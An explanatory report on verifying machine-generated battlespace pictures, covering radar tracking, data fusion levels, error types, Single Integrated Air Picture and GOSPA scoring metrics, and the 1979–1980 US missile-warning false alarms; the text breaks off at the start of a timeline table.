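# Checking Whether Machine-Generated Battlespace Pictures Are True Before Acting on Them

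## What a machine-made battlespace picture is and how it can be false

A situational picture is a shared display or report of what is in an area of operations, where it is and what it is doing. Armed forces also call it a common operational picture, because many headquarters, ships and aircraft are supposed to see the same one. Software now assembles most of it from radars, satellites, data links and databases, and language models have recently begun to write some of the accompanying text. The Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, drew on 179 data sources at one command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

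Most people who act on such a picture cannot see the objects in it. An officer in a ship's operations room has no window, and a planner at a headquarters may be a thousand kilometres away. They need the picture to match the ground truth, the real state of affairs as known independently of the system under test. In *Enhancing Dependability of the Battlefield Single Integrated Picture*, US Navy researchers Ceruti and Kaina (2003) quote a definition of the ideal picture as "timely, fused, accurate, scalable, and reliable information" from the whole battlespace. A false picture fails this definition, but it can look exactly like an accurate one on the screen.

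### One aircraft, from echo to sentence

Take an invented aircraft, 40 kilometres from a coastal radar station. A warship offshore has it on radar too.

The chain begins with detection. The station's radar sends out pulses and receives echoes from the aircraft and from waves, rain and birds. Software discards echoes weaker than a set threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter aircraft but also lets in more birds. Engineers chose the threshold, perhaps years ago, and an operator may be able to adjust it, but nobody looks at the echoes one by one.

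The next step is association, in which the software decides whether two reports concern the same object. For each object it has found, the software keeps a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, movement and identity. When a new detection arrives, the software predicts where each track should be by now and looks for one close enough to match. If none is, it may start a new track. Many errors start at this step. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, writing about air traffic control in the International Society of Information Fusion's magazine, *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), point out that a radar report typically comes without the aircraft's identity or with the wrong one, and that a false measurement can look like a sudden turn.

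The warship must make a second association. It has its own track of the aircraft and receives the station's track over a data link, and its software has to decide whether the two tracks are of the same aircraft. A 2003 report by SIAP SE TF, the American task force on the Single Integrated Air Picture, sets the standard for position accuracy as good enough for the right tracks to match. An operator can join or separate tracks by hand if he notices the error.

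The software then updates the position. Combining reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate is called fusion, and its simplest arithmetic also serves for combining a prediction with a new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error, squared) and R is the variance of the measurement. Say the track predicts a distance of 40.0 km, the radar measures 40.6 km, and each has a typical error of 300 metres. Then K is one half, the new estimate is 40.3 km, and its typical error drops to about 212 metres. This is a one-dimensional Kalman filter. Working trackers run several filters at once. The air traffic tracker that Blom and his co-authors describe had one each for steady flight, a change of speed, a left turn and a right turn, and weighted them by how probable each kind of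 motion was. The only people involved in this step are the designers, who supply the error figures. If they enter 300 metres for a radar whose typical error is really 900, the filter still runs normally, but the error it reports is wrong.

The aircraft has no identity yet. Under the American military standard that SIAP SE TF quotes, a track stays "pending" until it has gone through an identification process. Ceruti and Kaina divide that process into classification, which sorts a craft into hostile, neutral or friendly, and identification, which establishes exactly which craft it is, down to the number on the fuselage. One source of evidence is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A valid answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. No answer is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a broken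 transponder doesn't answer either. Software usually proposes a label by applying rules about IFF answers, speed, height and known air routes, and an operator accepts or changes it. Forces can also let the rules assign labels without an operator's review.

Then the software draws a symbol. Buffers and filters sit between the store of tracks and the screen, so the operator sees only a selection of the tracks, based on settings somebody configured. The 212 metres probably do not appear on the screen. On Link 16, a data link over which American and allied forces share tracks, each track carries a quality score from 0 to 15. The score measures only the accuracy of the position, so a track can have the top score and the wrong identity.

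In the last step, a staff officer, or a language model whose draft an officer reads, turns the symbols into a written assessment such as "This is probably a reconnaissance flight shadowing the convoy." Reconnaissance and shadowing are inferences made by a person or program, not radar measurements. A commander then decides whether to believe the assessment and what to do.

### Levels of fusion, and why truth gets harder to find

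Engineers sort these steps into levels. The scheme goes back to the 1980s and a US defence committee, the Joint Directors of Laboratories, whose initials give it the name "JDL model". In 2004 Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, set out a version that separates the levels by what the software has to join together and what it estimates as a result. Applied to the invented aircraft, it looks like this:

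| Level | What the software joins | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: signals | Observations to a feature | Whether a signal is there | This echo stands out from the noise |
| 1: objects | Observations to an object | Position, movement, identity | A four-engined aircraft flying north |
| 2: situations | Objects to one another | How they are related | It is keeping pace with the convoy |
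| 3: threats | A situation to someone's goals | Likely consequences | It will guide a submarine to the convoy |

Steinberg recalls in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that level 3 was originally called threat assessment. It is now called impact assessment, which covers more than threats. The preprint *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes in use at once in this field, so "Level 2" may mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion. A buyer whose contractor promises level 2 fusion should ask which of these the contractor means.

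The levels also need not be carried out in numerical order. Llinas and colleagues note that software can handle the same entity at all four levels at once, and can skip levels. In their history of the model for ISIF, Steinberg, Bowman and their co-authors allow people to perform any of the functions, at low levels as well as high ones. For example, an officer who recognises an aircraft through binoculars is doing level 1 work.

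The availability of ground truth varies from level to level. Evaluators can compare an aircraft's reported position with data from a satellite-navigation recorder on board, but only if the aircraft carries one. SIAP SE TF warns that when ordinary airliners pass through a live exercise, evaluators cannot always tell whether a surplus track came from an aircraft. They can still compare one unit's tracks with another's, which exposes disagreements but not errors that both units share.

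Object labels can still be checked, at least in principle. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) gives the example of software that labels a tank. An operator can call up the sensor data and look, though Pfaff adds that this is harder in practice than it sounds. At level 2, the relevant fact may be in the other side's orders. Four vehicles parked near one another are a missile battery if somebody has organised them as one. A photograph can't show whether somebody has, though captured papers might, months later.

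A level 3 claim may be about something that hasn't happened yet. Nobody can check "it will guide a submarine to the convoy" on the day it is written, and if fighters chase the aircraft off, nobody will ever learn what it would have done. Pfaff makes a related point that a plan can fail even though it was the best available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. A track record of good outcomes is therefore weaker evidence for level 3 claims than for tank labels. He suggests asking how well the whole arrangement of people, data and software fits its surroundings, which may help someone designing a headquarters but is less help to an officer who has ten minutes to judge a single sentence.

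She can check the level 1 claims that the sentence implies. "Shadowing the convoy" implies a position, a course and a speed over the past hour. If those claims are false, so is the sentence, but confirming them would only support the inference, not prove it.

### Nine ways to be wrong

The examples below are invented.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed object | A drone flies below the radar's horizon and no symbol appears. |
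| Phantom track (a track with no real object behind it) | Random noise crosses the threshold several times running, and the software starts a track over empty sea. |
| Duplicate track (a second track on an object that already has one) | Ship and shore radars differ by two kilometres about one helicopter, and the screen shows two. |
| Swapped identity | A tanker aircraft and a bomber cross paths, and each comes out with the other's label. |
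| Wrong label | A fishing boat gets a hostile symbol because its radar resembles a patrol boat's. |
| Wrong position | A misaligned sensor puts a column of trucks on the wrong bank of a river. |
| Stale record (an entry once true and not updated since the world changed) | The map still has a bridge that fell down last spring. |
| Forged input | Someone transmits position reports for a frigate that is in dry dock. |
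| Unsupported inference | A summary has the trucks "preparing to attack"; the sources show parked trucks. |

SIAP SE TF has precise terms for some of these faults (it calls phantoms "spurious" tracks and duplicates "ambiguous" tracks) and builds numerical measures on them. One fault can also cause another. Poor position accuracy, itself a fault, stops two tracks of one aircraft from matching, which creates a duplicate. It also allows the track numbers and identities of neighbouring aircraft to be swapped. Deleting the duplicate does not correct the position error that caused it.

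A swapped identity needs a different remedy from a wrong label. In the tanker and bomber example, both labels were correct an hour ago and rested on sound evidence. The error came later, in association, so rereading the original evidence will only confirm labels that are now on the wrong aircraft. The operator needs the history of the tracks, especially the moment when they crossed.

A missed object is harder to notice than any other fault because it leaves nothing on the screen to question. The area where it should appear looks like empty sea. To find it, someone has to compare the picture with a source that wasn't used to make it, or know which areas the sensors cannot cover.

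Ceruti and Kaina call for measures of timeliness to help decide when to ignore outdated data. The cutoff must depend on the object, since a ten-minute-old position is useless for a jet and fine for a bridge. But a bridge's entry can stay in a database for years with nothing in it to prompt anyone to check it again.

### Where the disagreement goes

Suppose the coastal station reports the aircraft at one point and the warship reports it ten kilometres from there. If the software treats the two reports as one aircraft and weights them equally, it draws a single symbol halfway between them, where neither radar detected anything. Llinas and colleagues observe that most common fusion methods make the "optimistic assumption" that sources are equally reliable, and that this is often incorrect.

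Some contradictions cannot be averaged, such as one source reporting a transport and another a bomber. For these, Llinas and colleagues describe the rules that most belief-revision methods follow: the result must be consistent, it should differ as little as possible from what the system held before, and new information takes priority over old. Software that works this way drops whichever belief has the weakest standing. The operator sees only the belief that remains, on a display that shows no conflict.

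They have doubts about the rules themselves. When several sources report at different times about something that has not changed, the order of arrival doesn't show which report matters most, so the software should not automatically prefer the newest. For moving objects, the software may reject a report because it lies too far from what the track predicted. That is sensible when the report is a glitch, but if the aircraft really has done something unexpected, the software discards the one report that was right. They say that telling a contradiction from a real change in the world is still a problem.

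Agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because one may be a copy of the other. The station might send the warship the earlier estimate of 40.3 km, with its typical error of 212 metres, and the warship might send it back as its own track. If the station's software treats the returned track as an independent estimate and fuses the two, the stated error falls from 212 to 150 metres, although nobody has measured anything new. Chong, Govaers and Koch, also in the ISIF issue, describe two lines of research on this double counting. One removes the shared information before combining the estimates, and the other works out how correlated their errors are and allows for it. Both require information about where the software's inputs came from.

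Provenance is the record of which source an item came from, when it came, and what was done to it on the way. This record is easily lost. On older American warships, a processor translated incoming messages from different data links into one format, and the operator could not find out which link a message had arrived on.

Leaving sensor conflicts off the display still makes sense, because a person watching two hundred tracks cannot resolve every conflict, and a display that showed them all would be unusable. To avoid losing the rejected reports, Llinas and colleagues take a method from earlier work on belief revision that keeps two stores. One holds every report, including contradictory ones, and the other holds the consistent set currently selected by the system. Software can then restore a rejected report when later evidence supports it. If operators can also open a symbol and read the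 reports that were rejected, the main display can stay uncluttered.

### Accurate on average, true now, relied on rightly

People often ask whether such a system "works". That runs together three questions with different answers.

A machine-made picture raises three separate questions. The first is whether the system is accurate on average, which evaluators answer by testing it on many objects whose ground truth they know. The second is whether the particular symbol now on the screen is true. A system may label 98 of 100 test objects correctly and get both of its errors on low-flying helicopters, so its average should give little comfort to an officer looking at a low-flying helicopter. The third is whether the operator relies on the system to the right degree. An operator can accept a false track from an excellent system, or dismiss a true one from a poor system because that system has been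 wrong all week.

Confidence calibration is how closely the confidence a system assigns to its labels matches how often those labels are correct. If a well-calibrated system assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a thousand labels, about eight hundred should be correct.

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability for the task at hand. If a system usually gets positions right but often gets identity labels wrong, an operator who accepts the positions and double-checks the labels is well calibrated.

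Good confidence calibration helps with trust calibration but does not guarantee it. The operator has to see the 80 per cent, believe it and have time to act on it, and even then she cannot tell from the figure whether this label is one of the two hundred wrong ones. The most common worry is over-reliance through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to stop looking for such evidence.

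Checking a single item in the picture requires independent evidence, meaning evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the item. A second screen fed by the same radar is not independent, because an error in the radar data would appear on both screens. If the item is an aircraft, a telephone call to the airfield it supposedly left might provide independent evidence.

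## Scoring an air picture against known truth

Evaluators can test whether a system is accurate on average by flying aircraft with position recorders and comparing the recordings with each unit's tracks. The United States developed a detailed method for this comparison in its Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) programme, which aimed to give each airborne object in a theatre one track and one track number shared by all units.

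Masinsin (2000) recounts in *The Single Integrated Air Picture* that in August 1999 the Pentagon committee that approves military requirements found a recurring problem in exercises and operations: command systems from different services could not maintain a coherent picture between them. The committee backed the appointment of one organisation to engineer a solution. That organisation needed a way to tell whether a change to a radar or a data link was an improvement, but the existing measures overlapped or lacked exact definitions. It therefore issued a set of eight attributes in 2001 and revised them in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003).

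### The eight attributes

"Aircraft" in this table includes helicopters, drones and cruise missiles. "Matched" tracks are those that evaluators have assigned to a real aircraft.

| Attribute | Formula | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with at least one track ÷ aircraft present | 100% |
| Clarity: ambiguous tracks | Matched tracks ÷ aircraft tracked | 1 |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | Unmatched tracks ÷ all tracks | 0% |
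| Continuity: number changes | Sum over aircraft of (track numbers used − 1) ÷ total time tracked | 0 |
| Continuity: longest segment | Sum over aircraft of the longest time under one number ÷ total flight time | 100% |
| Kinematic accuracy (position and velocity separately) | √(sum of squared errors ÷ number of matched tracks) | 0 |
| ID completeness | (Aircraft tracked − aircraft not identified) ÷ aircraft tracked | 100% |
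| ID correctness | Aircraft correctly identified ÷ aircraft tracked | 100% |
| ID clarity | Aircraft with contradictory labels ÷ aircraft tracked | 0% |
| Commonality | Matched tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity ÷ matched tracks that at least one unit holds | 100% |

Evaluators compute most of these measures for one unit at one moment, then average them over the exercise, giving more weight to busy periods. Suppose one aircraft flies for nine hours and the system tracks it throughout, then twenty fly for one hour and the system tracks ten. A plain average of the hourly completeness scores is 95 per cent. Weighted by the number of aircraft, the average is 19 ÷ 29, or about 66 per cent, which better reflects that the system missed half the aircraft in the busy hour.

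Continuity is measured by how often an aircraft's track number changes. An aircraft tracked for two hours under four successive numbers has three changes, or 1.5 an hour. These changes matter because the software stores all its information about an aircraft, including its identity, under the track number, so the identity may be lost when the number changes.

Evaluators score identity by placing each tracked aircraft in one of four states. An aircraft is correct if at least one of its tracks has the right label and none has a wrong one. It is incorrect if at least one track has a wrong label and none has the right one. It is ambiguous if its tracks include both right and wrong labels, and not identified if all of them are labeled "unknown" or "pending". Evaluators calculate these scores separately for friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft so that good results for friendly aircraft cannot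 hide bad ones for airliners.

A reader needs ID completeness and ID correctness together. If a system tracks 100 aircraft, labels the 30 easiest and gets all 30 right, it scores 30 per cent on both measures, because both are calculated out of all 100 aircraft. But the Pentagon's requirement for correct identification, as the SIAP System Engineering Task Force interprets it, is the ratio of correctness to completeness, which here is 100 per cent. A separate requirement on ID completeness prevents a system from passing by labelling only the easy aircraft. Its threshold is highest for friends and lowest for neutrals, which the planners expected to be the hardest to identify. The published report gives these thresholds only as the placeholders XX, YY and ZZ.

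Commonality does not require the picture to be true. If every ship labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the track still counts as common. The position test is also loose, with a default altitude tolerance of 20,000 feet (about six kilometres) either way.

The requirements documents mention timeliness, but the task force did not make it a ninth attribute because it reasoned that late data already lowers the other scores. If a jet flies at 250 metres a second and its track arrives eight seconds late with no correction for the delay, the symbol is two kilometres behind the aircraft, which appears as a position error. The evaluators then have to trace the error to the network rather than the radar.

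All eight attributes describe the tracks in a unit's central store that its operators could display. They do not record whether an operator had filtered a track off the screen.

### Which track belongs to which aircraft

Evaluators must decide which track goes with which aircraft before they can use any of these formulas. The 2003 report leaves the procedure to a companion volume, but the steps are much the same in any test. The evaluators choose a series of scoring times and use each aircraft's recorder to work out where it was at each time. They measure the distance from every track to every aircraft and rule out pairs that are too far apart. Then they apply a matching rule to the remaining pairs.

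The rule for matching tracks to aircraft can change the score even when the radar data are identical. Suppose aircraft A is at 0 km along a line and aircraft B is at 3 km, with one track at 2 km and another at 7 km. If each track is matched to the nearest aircraft, both go to B. A counts as missed and B as duplicated, so completeness is 50 per cent. If the rule allows only one track per aircraft and minimises the total distance, the first track goes to A and the second to B, so completeness is 100 per cent and there is no duplicate.

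The cutoff distance also affects the score. MathWorks' *trackassignmentmetrics system object*, a manual page for a commercial scoring tool, defines the cutoff relative to the track's own stated error instead of in kilometres. A track that lies 1.5 km from its aircraft with a stated error of 200 metres could then fail to match, and the evaluators would record one missed aircraft and one phantom. The same track would match if its stated error were 2 km.

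Matching tracks to objects is cleaner in a simulation, because analysts know which simulated object produced each radar detection. They can match a track to the object that supplied most of its detections, even when two objects fly close together. This method can't be used with real echoes, which carry no record of which object produced them.

Software details can also affect identity scores. Stone Soup is an open-source tracking package that implements the SIAP measures. According to *Track-to-truth metrics*, documentation from an older release of the package, the identity comparison uses the last label a track held. A track with the wrong label for 59 minutes and the right one for the final minute therefore counts as right for the whole hour.

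### What went wrong in ASCIET 99

ASCIET 99, the 1999 evaluation by the All Services Combat Identification Evaluation Team, took place before the task force's reports and shows which faults occurred in practice. Every two years, the team tested how well American air defence units passed identity information to the people who would have to shoot. The numerical scores from 1999 are classified, but Masinsin had access to the report and published colour ratings instead, with red meaning significant harm to the mission, yellow minor harm and green no significant harm. Completeness got a yellow, while clarity and continuity of identification both got a red. Commonality got separate ratings over land and over water, one between yellow and green and the other between yellow and red.

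These ratings are one officer's qualitative judgement, and he was arguing for the SIAP. The observations he quotes from the ASCIET report are better evidence. Operators and observers noted "a high incidence of redundant tracks", meaning duplicates. Identified tracks reverted to "unknown", usually because the system had temporarily lost a hostile aircraft that had manoeuvred or descended below radar coverage. The report described another fault as more dangerous, the "tendency for 'friend' tracks to become associated with 'hostile' groups", which mostly occurred after two tracks had swapped or the software had matched the wrong ones.

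Some of the trouble came from the links between units. Link 16 had eight identity categories, while the older Link 11 had about half as many and no equivalent for "suspect". When a Link 16 unit passed on a suspect track, the receiving system might change it to "hostile" or "unknown", or not display it at all. One aircraft in the exercise, the RC-135 Rivet Joint, could identify other aircraft from their electronic emissions but could not enter the result into the data link, so its operators read identities out over a voice channel and someone at the other end typed them in.

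Units also missed messages altogether. Masinsin cites a separate, undated briefing about USS Horne, whose Link 11 connectivity with other units ranged from under 15 per cent to 80 per cent, depending on the radio frequency. At 15 per cent connectivity, a ship's picture can differ greatly from its neighbours' even if its radar and software are perfect.

Even with access to the numbers, readers could not directly compare the ASCIET results with scores under the 2003 definitions. In ASCIET 99 a display was complete if it held at least one track on a formation of aircraft, whereas the 2003 formula counts individual aircraft. Four fighters in formation with one track between them would score 100 per cent under the first definition and 25 per cent under the second. The task force knew that operators often deliberately use a single track for a formation, labelled with the number of aircraft, and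 planned to adapt the formulas.

### How far a misaligned radar moves an aircraft

Masinsin names poor alignment to north as the most basic cause of duplicates. A radar measures the direction of an aircraft relative to its own idea of north. If that is slightly off, every aircraft it reports shifts sideways around the radar by

sideways error = misalignment in radians × distance

A radar misalignment of 5 milliradians, about 0.3 degrees, shifts the plotted position of an aircraft 20 km away by 100 metres. At 300 km the shift is 0.005 × 300 = 1.5 km. A shift of even 10 km at that distance would require a misalignment of 33 milliradians, nearly two degrees, so Masinsin's estimate that an error of a few milliradians comes to tens of kilometres at long range is too large.

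He is still right that small misalignments can produce duplicates, because 1.5 km is more than enough to cause one. The invented track in the first section had a stated error of 212 metres. Software that relies on this figure and receives a second track 1.5 km away will probably treat the two tracks as separate aircraft.

More measurements don't reduce a misaligned radar's 1.5 km error, because the radar is wrong in the same direction every time. The filter's stated error still falls as measurements accumulate, because it is calculated as if the errors were random, and random errors point in different directions and partly cancel out.

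Crews can compare two radars' reports of the same aircraft and rotate one picture until it fits the other, which removes the duplicate symbols. Both radars may still be off true north, in which case commonality would be perfect but every symbol would be in the wrong place. To detect that error, crews need an aircraft or landmark whose position they know from another source, such as satellite navigation.

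### One number for the whole picture

The eight attributes produce eleven numbers, or more if the identity scores are split by allegiance. If one contractor's tracker misses fewer aircraft and another's shows fewer false ones, these scores alone do not establish which to buy. Researchers who design tracking algorithms have the same problem when they compare them, and many use a single measure of the distance between the true set of objects and the estimated set.

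An older measure of this kind, OSPA (optimal sub-pattern assignment), had an odd property. With no aircraft in the sky, it gave the same error for one phantom as for a hundred, because it divided the total by the size of the larger set. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, removed the division and changed the penalty. The result, GOSPA, is

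GOSPA = [ sum of dᵖ over matched pairs + (cᵖ ÷ 2) × (missed + false) ]^(1/p)

Here d is the distance between an aircraft and its matched track, and each aircraft can have only one matched track. An unmatched aircraft counts as missed, and an unmatched track counts as false. The evaluator chooses c, the greatest distance at which a match is still worth making, and p, which sets how heavily large errors count. With p = 1, the errors simply add up. The software looks for the matching that gives the lowest total.

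Each leftover carries a penalty of half of cᵖ so that the score is the same whether the software pairs a distant aircraft and track or leaves them unpaired. If the two are so far apart that the track obviously belongs to something else, the system has made two mistakes, a miss and a false track, and their penalties add up to cᵖ. That is also the maximum penalty for a matched pair.

Removing the division without changing the penalty would not have been enough. Rahmathullah and colleagues simulated a tracker that reported ten false targets and missed none, one or both of two real ones. As the misses increased from none to two, the error on the undivided version of OSPA fell from 84.5 to 80, because the formula paired each missed target with a false one and counted the pair as one error. The GOSPA error rose from 44.5 to 48 over the same range.

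### Ten aircraft and eleven tracks

In a simple example, ten aircraft are at least 50 km apart and the system shows eleven tracks. Nine of the tracks are each 1 km from a different aircraft. The tenth is a duplicate, 2 km from an aircraft that already has a track, and the eleventh is a phantom. The remaining aircraft has no track, and the duplicate and the phantom are both more than 10 km from it.

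Completeness is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. For GOSPA, let p = 1 and c = 10 km, so that each leftover costs 5 km. The nine matched pairs contribute 9 km, the missed aircraft 5 km, and the duplicate and the phantom 10 km between them:

9 + 5 + 10 = 24 km

Now suppose one friendly aircraft with a single track is labeled hostile and all the other labels are right.

| Measure | All labels right | One friend labelled hostile |
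|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 90% | 90% |
| Matched tracks per tracked aircraft | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Spurious tracks | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Position error | 1.14 km | 1.14 km |
| GOSPA | 24 km | 24 km |
| ID correctness | 100% | 88.9% |

Changing one of nine correct identifications to a wrong one doesn't affect completeness or GOSPA, although this is the change most likely to get somebody killed. (In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.) Only ID correctness falls, from nine out of nine to eight out of nine, and that drop looks modest on a chart.

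A system would also get a GOSPA of 24 km if it tracked all ten aircraft with no spare tracks but put each symbol 2.4 km from its aircraft's true position. A commander would probably prefer that picture for counting the enemy's aircraft, and the earlier one for aiming at the nine it shows. Anyone who reports GOSPA should therefore report its parts as well.

Luck can also improve the score. If the phantom had appeared 6 km from the missed aircraft, the software would have paired the two and GOSPA would have dropped to 20 km, even though the radar still would not have detected that aircraft.

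GOSPA ignores labels only if d measures only position. García-Fernández, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* that an object's description can include its type. An evaluator could add, say, 4 km to the distance whenever the label is wrong, and the example would then score 28 km. The 4 km figure would be hard to justify, because a wrong label on an airliner does not do the same harm as one on a drone.

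### Missed aircraft, switched tracks and stated doubt

Ordinary GOSPA penalizes a missed aircraft and a false track equally. García-Fernández and colleagues let the evaluator weight them differently with a parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, which sets the penalty at ρ × cᵖ for a false track and (1 − ρ) × cᵖ for a missed aircraft. They note that radar designers traditionally start by setting a very low false-alarm rate, which treats a false alarm as the worse error, while a miss is the greater concern for makers of self-driving cars.

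This choice can reverse a ranking. For example, a rival to the system above might track all ten aircraft to within 1 km but also report four false tracks. If misses and false tracks carry equal penalties, the first system has the lower error, 24 km against 30 km. With ρ = 0.2, a miss adds 8 km and a false track adds 2 km, so the rival has the lower error, 18 km against 21 km. Evaluators of image-recognition software also have to choose how to weigh misses against false alarms.

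A version called trajectory GOSPA scores whole flights instead of single moments and adds a penalty each time the track matched to an aircraft changes. This would catch the swapped tracks of ASCIET 99, at least when evaluators can tell the aircraft apart. It would still not detect that a friendly aircraft had been mislabeled from the start.

Modern trackers often attach a probability to each track, such as an 80 per cent chance that the object exists. Xia, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA*, include these probabilities in the score. At a single moment, with p = 1 and a track whose stated probability is r, the costs are:

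- for a track matched to a real aircraft, r × d + (1 − r) × c ÷ 2
- for a phantom, r × c ÷ 2

With c = 10 km, the penalty for a phantom is 1 km if the tracker gave it a probability of 20 per cent, and 4.5 km if it gave 90 per cent. That seems fair, since the user had been warned in the first case.

Xia and colleagues tested the measure in 100 simulations in which six objects converged and then separated, and the simulated sensor missed 30 per cent of detections. The new score mostly rose and fell with ordinary trajectory GOSPA, but the two differed when objects disappeared. At that point the ordinary version recorded more missed detections, while the probabilistic one showed that the trackers still placed the objects roughly correctly but gave less certain estimates of whether they existed. An engineer would need to fix that fault differently from a missed detection.

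However, the score does not reward calibrated confidence. Suppose a tracker shows ten tracks, of which seven are real and 1 km off and three are phantoms. If it assigns each track a calibrated probability of 70 per cent, each real track adds 2.2 km to the score and each phantom adds 3.5 km, for a total of 25.9 km. If it assigns each track a probability of 100 per cent, the total is 7 + 15 = 22 km. The overconfident tracker gets the better (lower) score, so evaluators have to test calibration separately.

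### Away from the test range

A score also depends on the conditions of the test. Masinsin describes a Marine Corps air defence centre that could hold 250 tracks and discarded any more without showing them to the operator. During a naval experiment off Virginia, near a busy airport and a naval air station, he saw more than 400 tracks. With 400 real aircraft, completeness could not exceed 62.5 per cent even if the radar worked perfectly, and a test with fifty aircraft would not have revealed this limit.

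Weather can have a similar effect. Layers of humid air over coastal water can bend a radar beam and trap it near the surface, leaving a blind zone above where a cruise missile stays undetected until it descends. Patches of turbulent air can return echoes that drift at about 60 knots and look like small aircraft. Test planners can look for days with these conditions, but range time is expensive, so they mostly test in whatever weather they get.

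An enemy can send his aircraft in behind a ridge or on the day the humid layer forms, jam one radar and not another, or put more objects in the air than the software can hold. The task force planned to run its analyses on several scenarios so that the results would not depend on a single one. That helps, but its own planners wrote the scenarios, and an enemy who knows of a situation they left out has good reason to attack that way.

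In combat, evaluators also lack position recordings from hostile aircraft. Friendly aircraft still record their own positions, so a staff can check afterwards how well the picture showed its own side. For hostile aircraft, the staff can count how often track numbers changed and how often two ships' pictures disagreed, but it cannot calculate completeness because nobody knows how many aircraft were there.

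## The missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Evaluators on a test range can score a system against aircraft whose positions they know, but nobody has ever had a real nuclear missile attack to score a warning system against. Its crews therefore have to check each alarm as it comes, usually within minutes. Declassified documents show two American checks in detail and a Soviet one in outline.

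In 1979 the American warning computers were at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. They collected data from satellites and radars and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve command centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

### Heat first, then radar

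The system confirmed a launch in two steps. Satellites detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars later picked up the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) calls this "dual phenomenology". The Armed Services Committee had asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate the 1980 alarms.

Whatever causes a false alarm in a heat sensor probably won't cause one in a radar, and vice versa. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. If there had been a heat-detecting satellite, it would have shown no launches.

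Confirming a missile warning takes time. The satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of land-based missiles, and the northern radars about 15, so a commander who waited for the radars lost 10 to 15 minutes, as much as half of his warning time. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast left far less time. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile, and William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took a call about it at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

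SAC dealt with the delay by taking steps it could reverse, such as sending bomber crews to start their engines, before anyone had confirmed the warning. The command posts also had three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held the lowest kind, and Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. The next level was the threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers. The highest was the missile attack conference, which included the president and which nobody had ever convened.

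A lack of detections from a sensor can also show that a warning is false, but only if the sensor is working and the missiles would already have come into its view.

### November 1979: a test that looked real

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an account that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack got into NORAD's live computers, and the screens showed a mass raid that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A National Security Archive headline gives the total as 1,400.

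The display gave the crews little reason for doubt, because the simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as having the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Comparing screens did not help, because NORAD's computers had sent the same simulated attack to SAC and the Pentagon.

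SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, which helped. By Brown's account, officers there noticed within a minute that the warning didn't fit. NORAD's own staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's duty officer had convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment.

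By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, while Brown wrote that no American nuclear force had raised its alert. He wrote his memo the same month, but he was also trying to reassure Carter.

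According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was running test software on its operational computers, and the test data somehow crossed to the live display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the test centre that followed at $16 million.

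Test data again passed for real data on 5 and 6 March 1980, before the centre opened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that in the second case an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The officers recognised the error immediately because the organisers had told every command post about the test 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open throughout. Unlike the crews in November, they knew where the data had probably come from.

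### June 1980: counts that kept changing

On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned six days later and lasted much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from documents that sometimes conflict. The times below are Eastern.

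| Time | Event |
|---|---|
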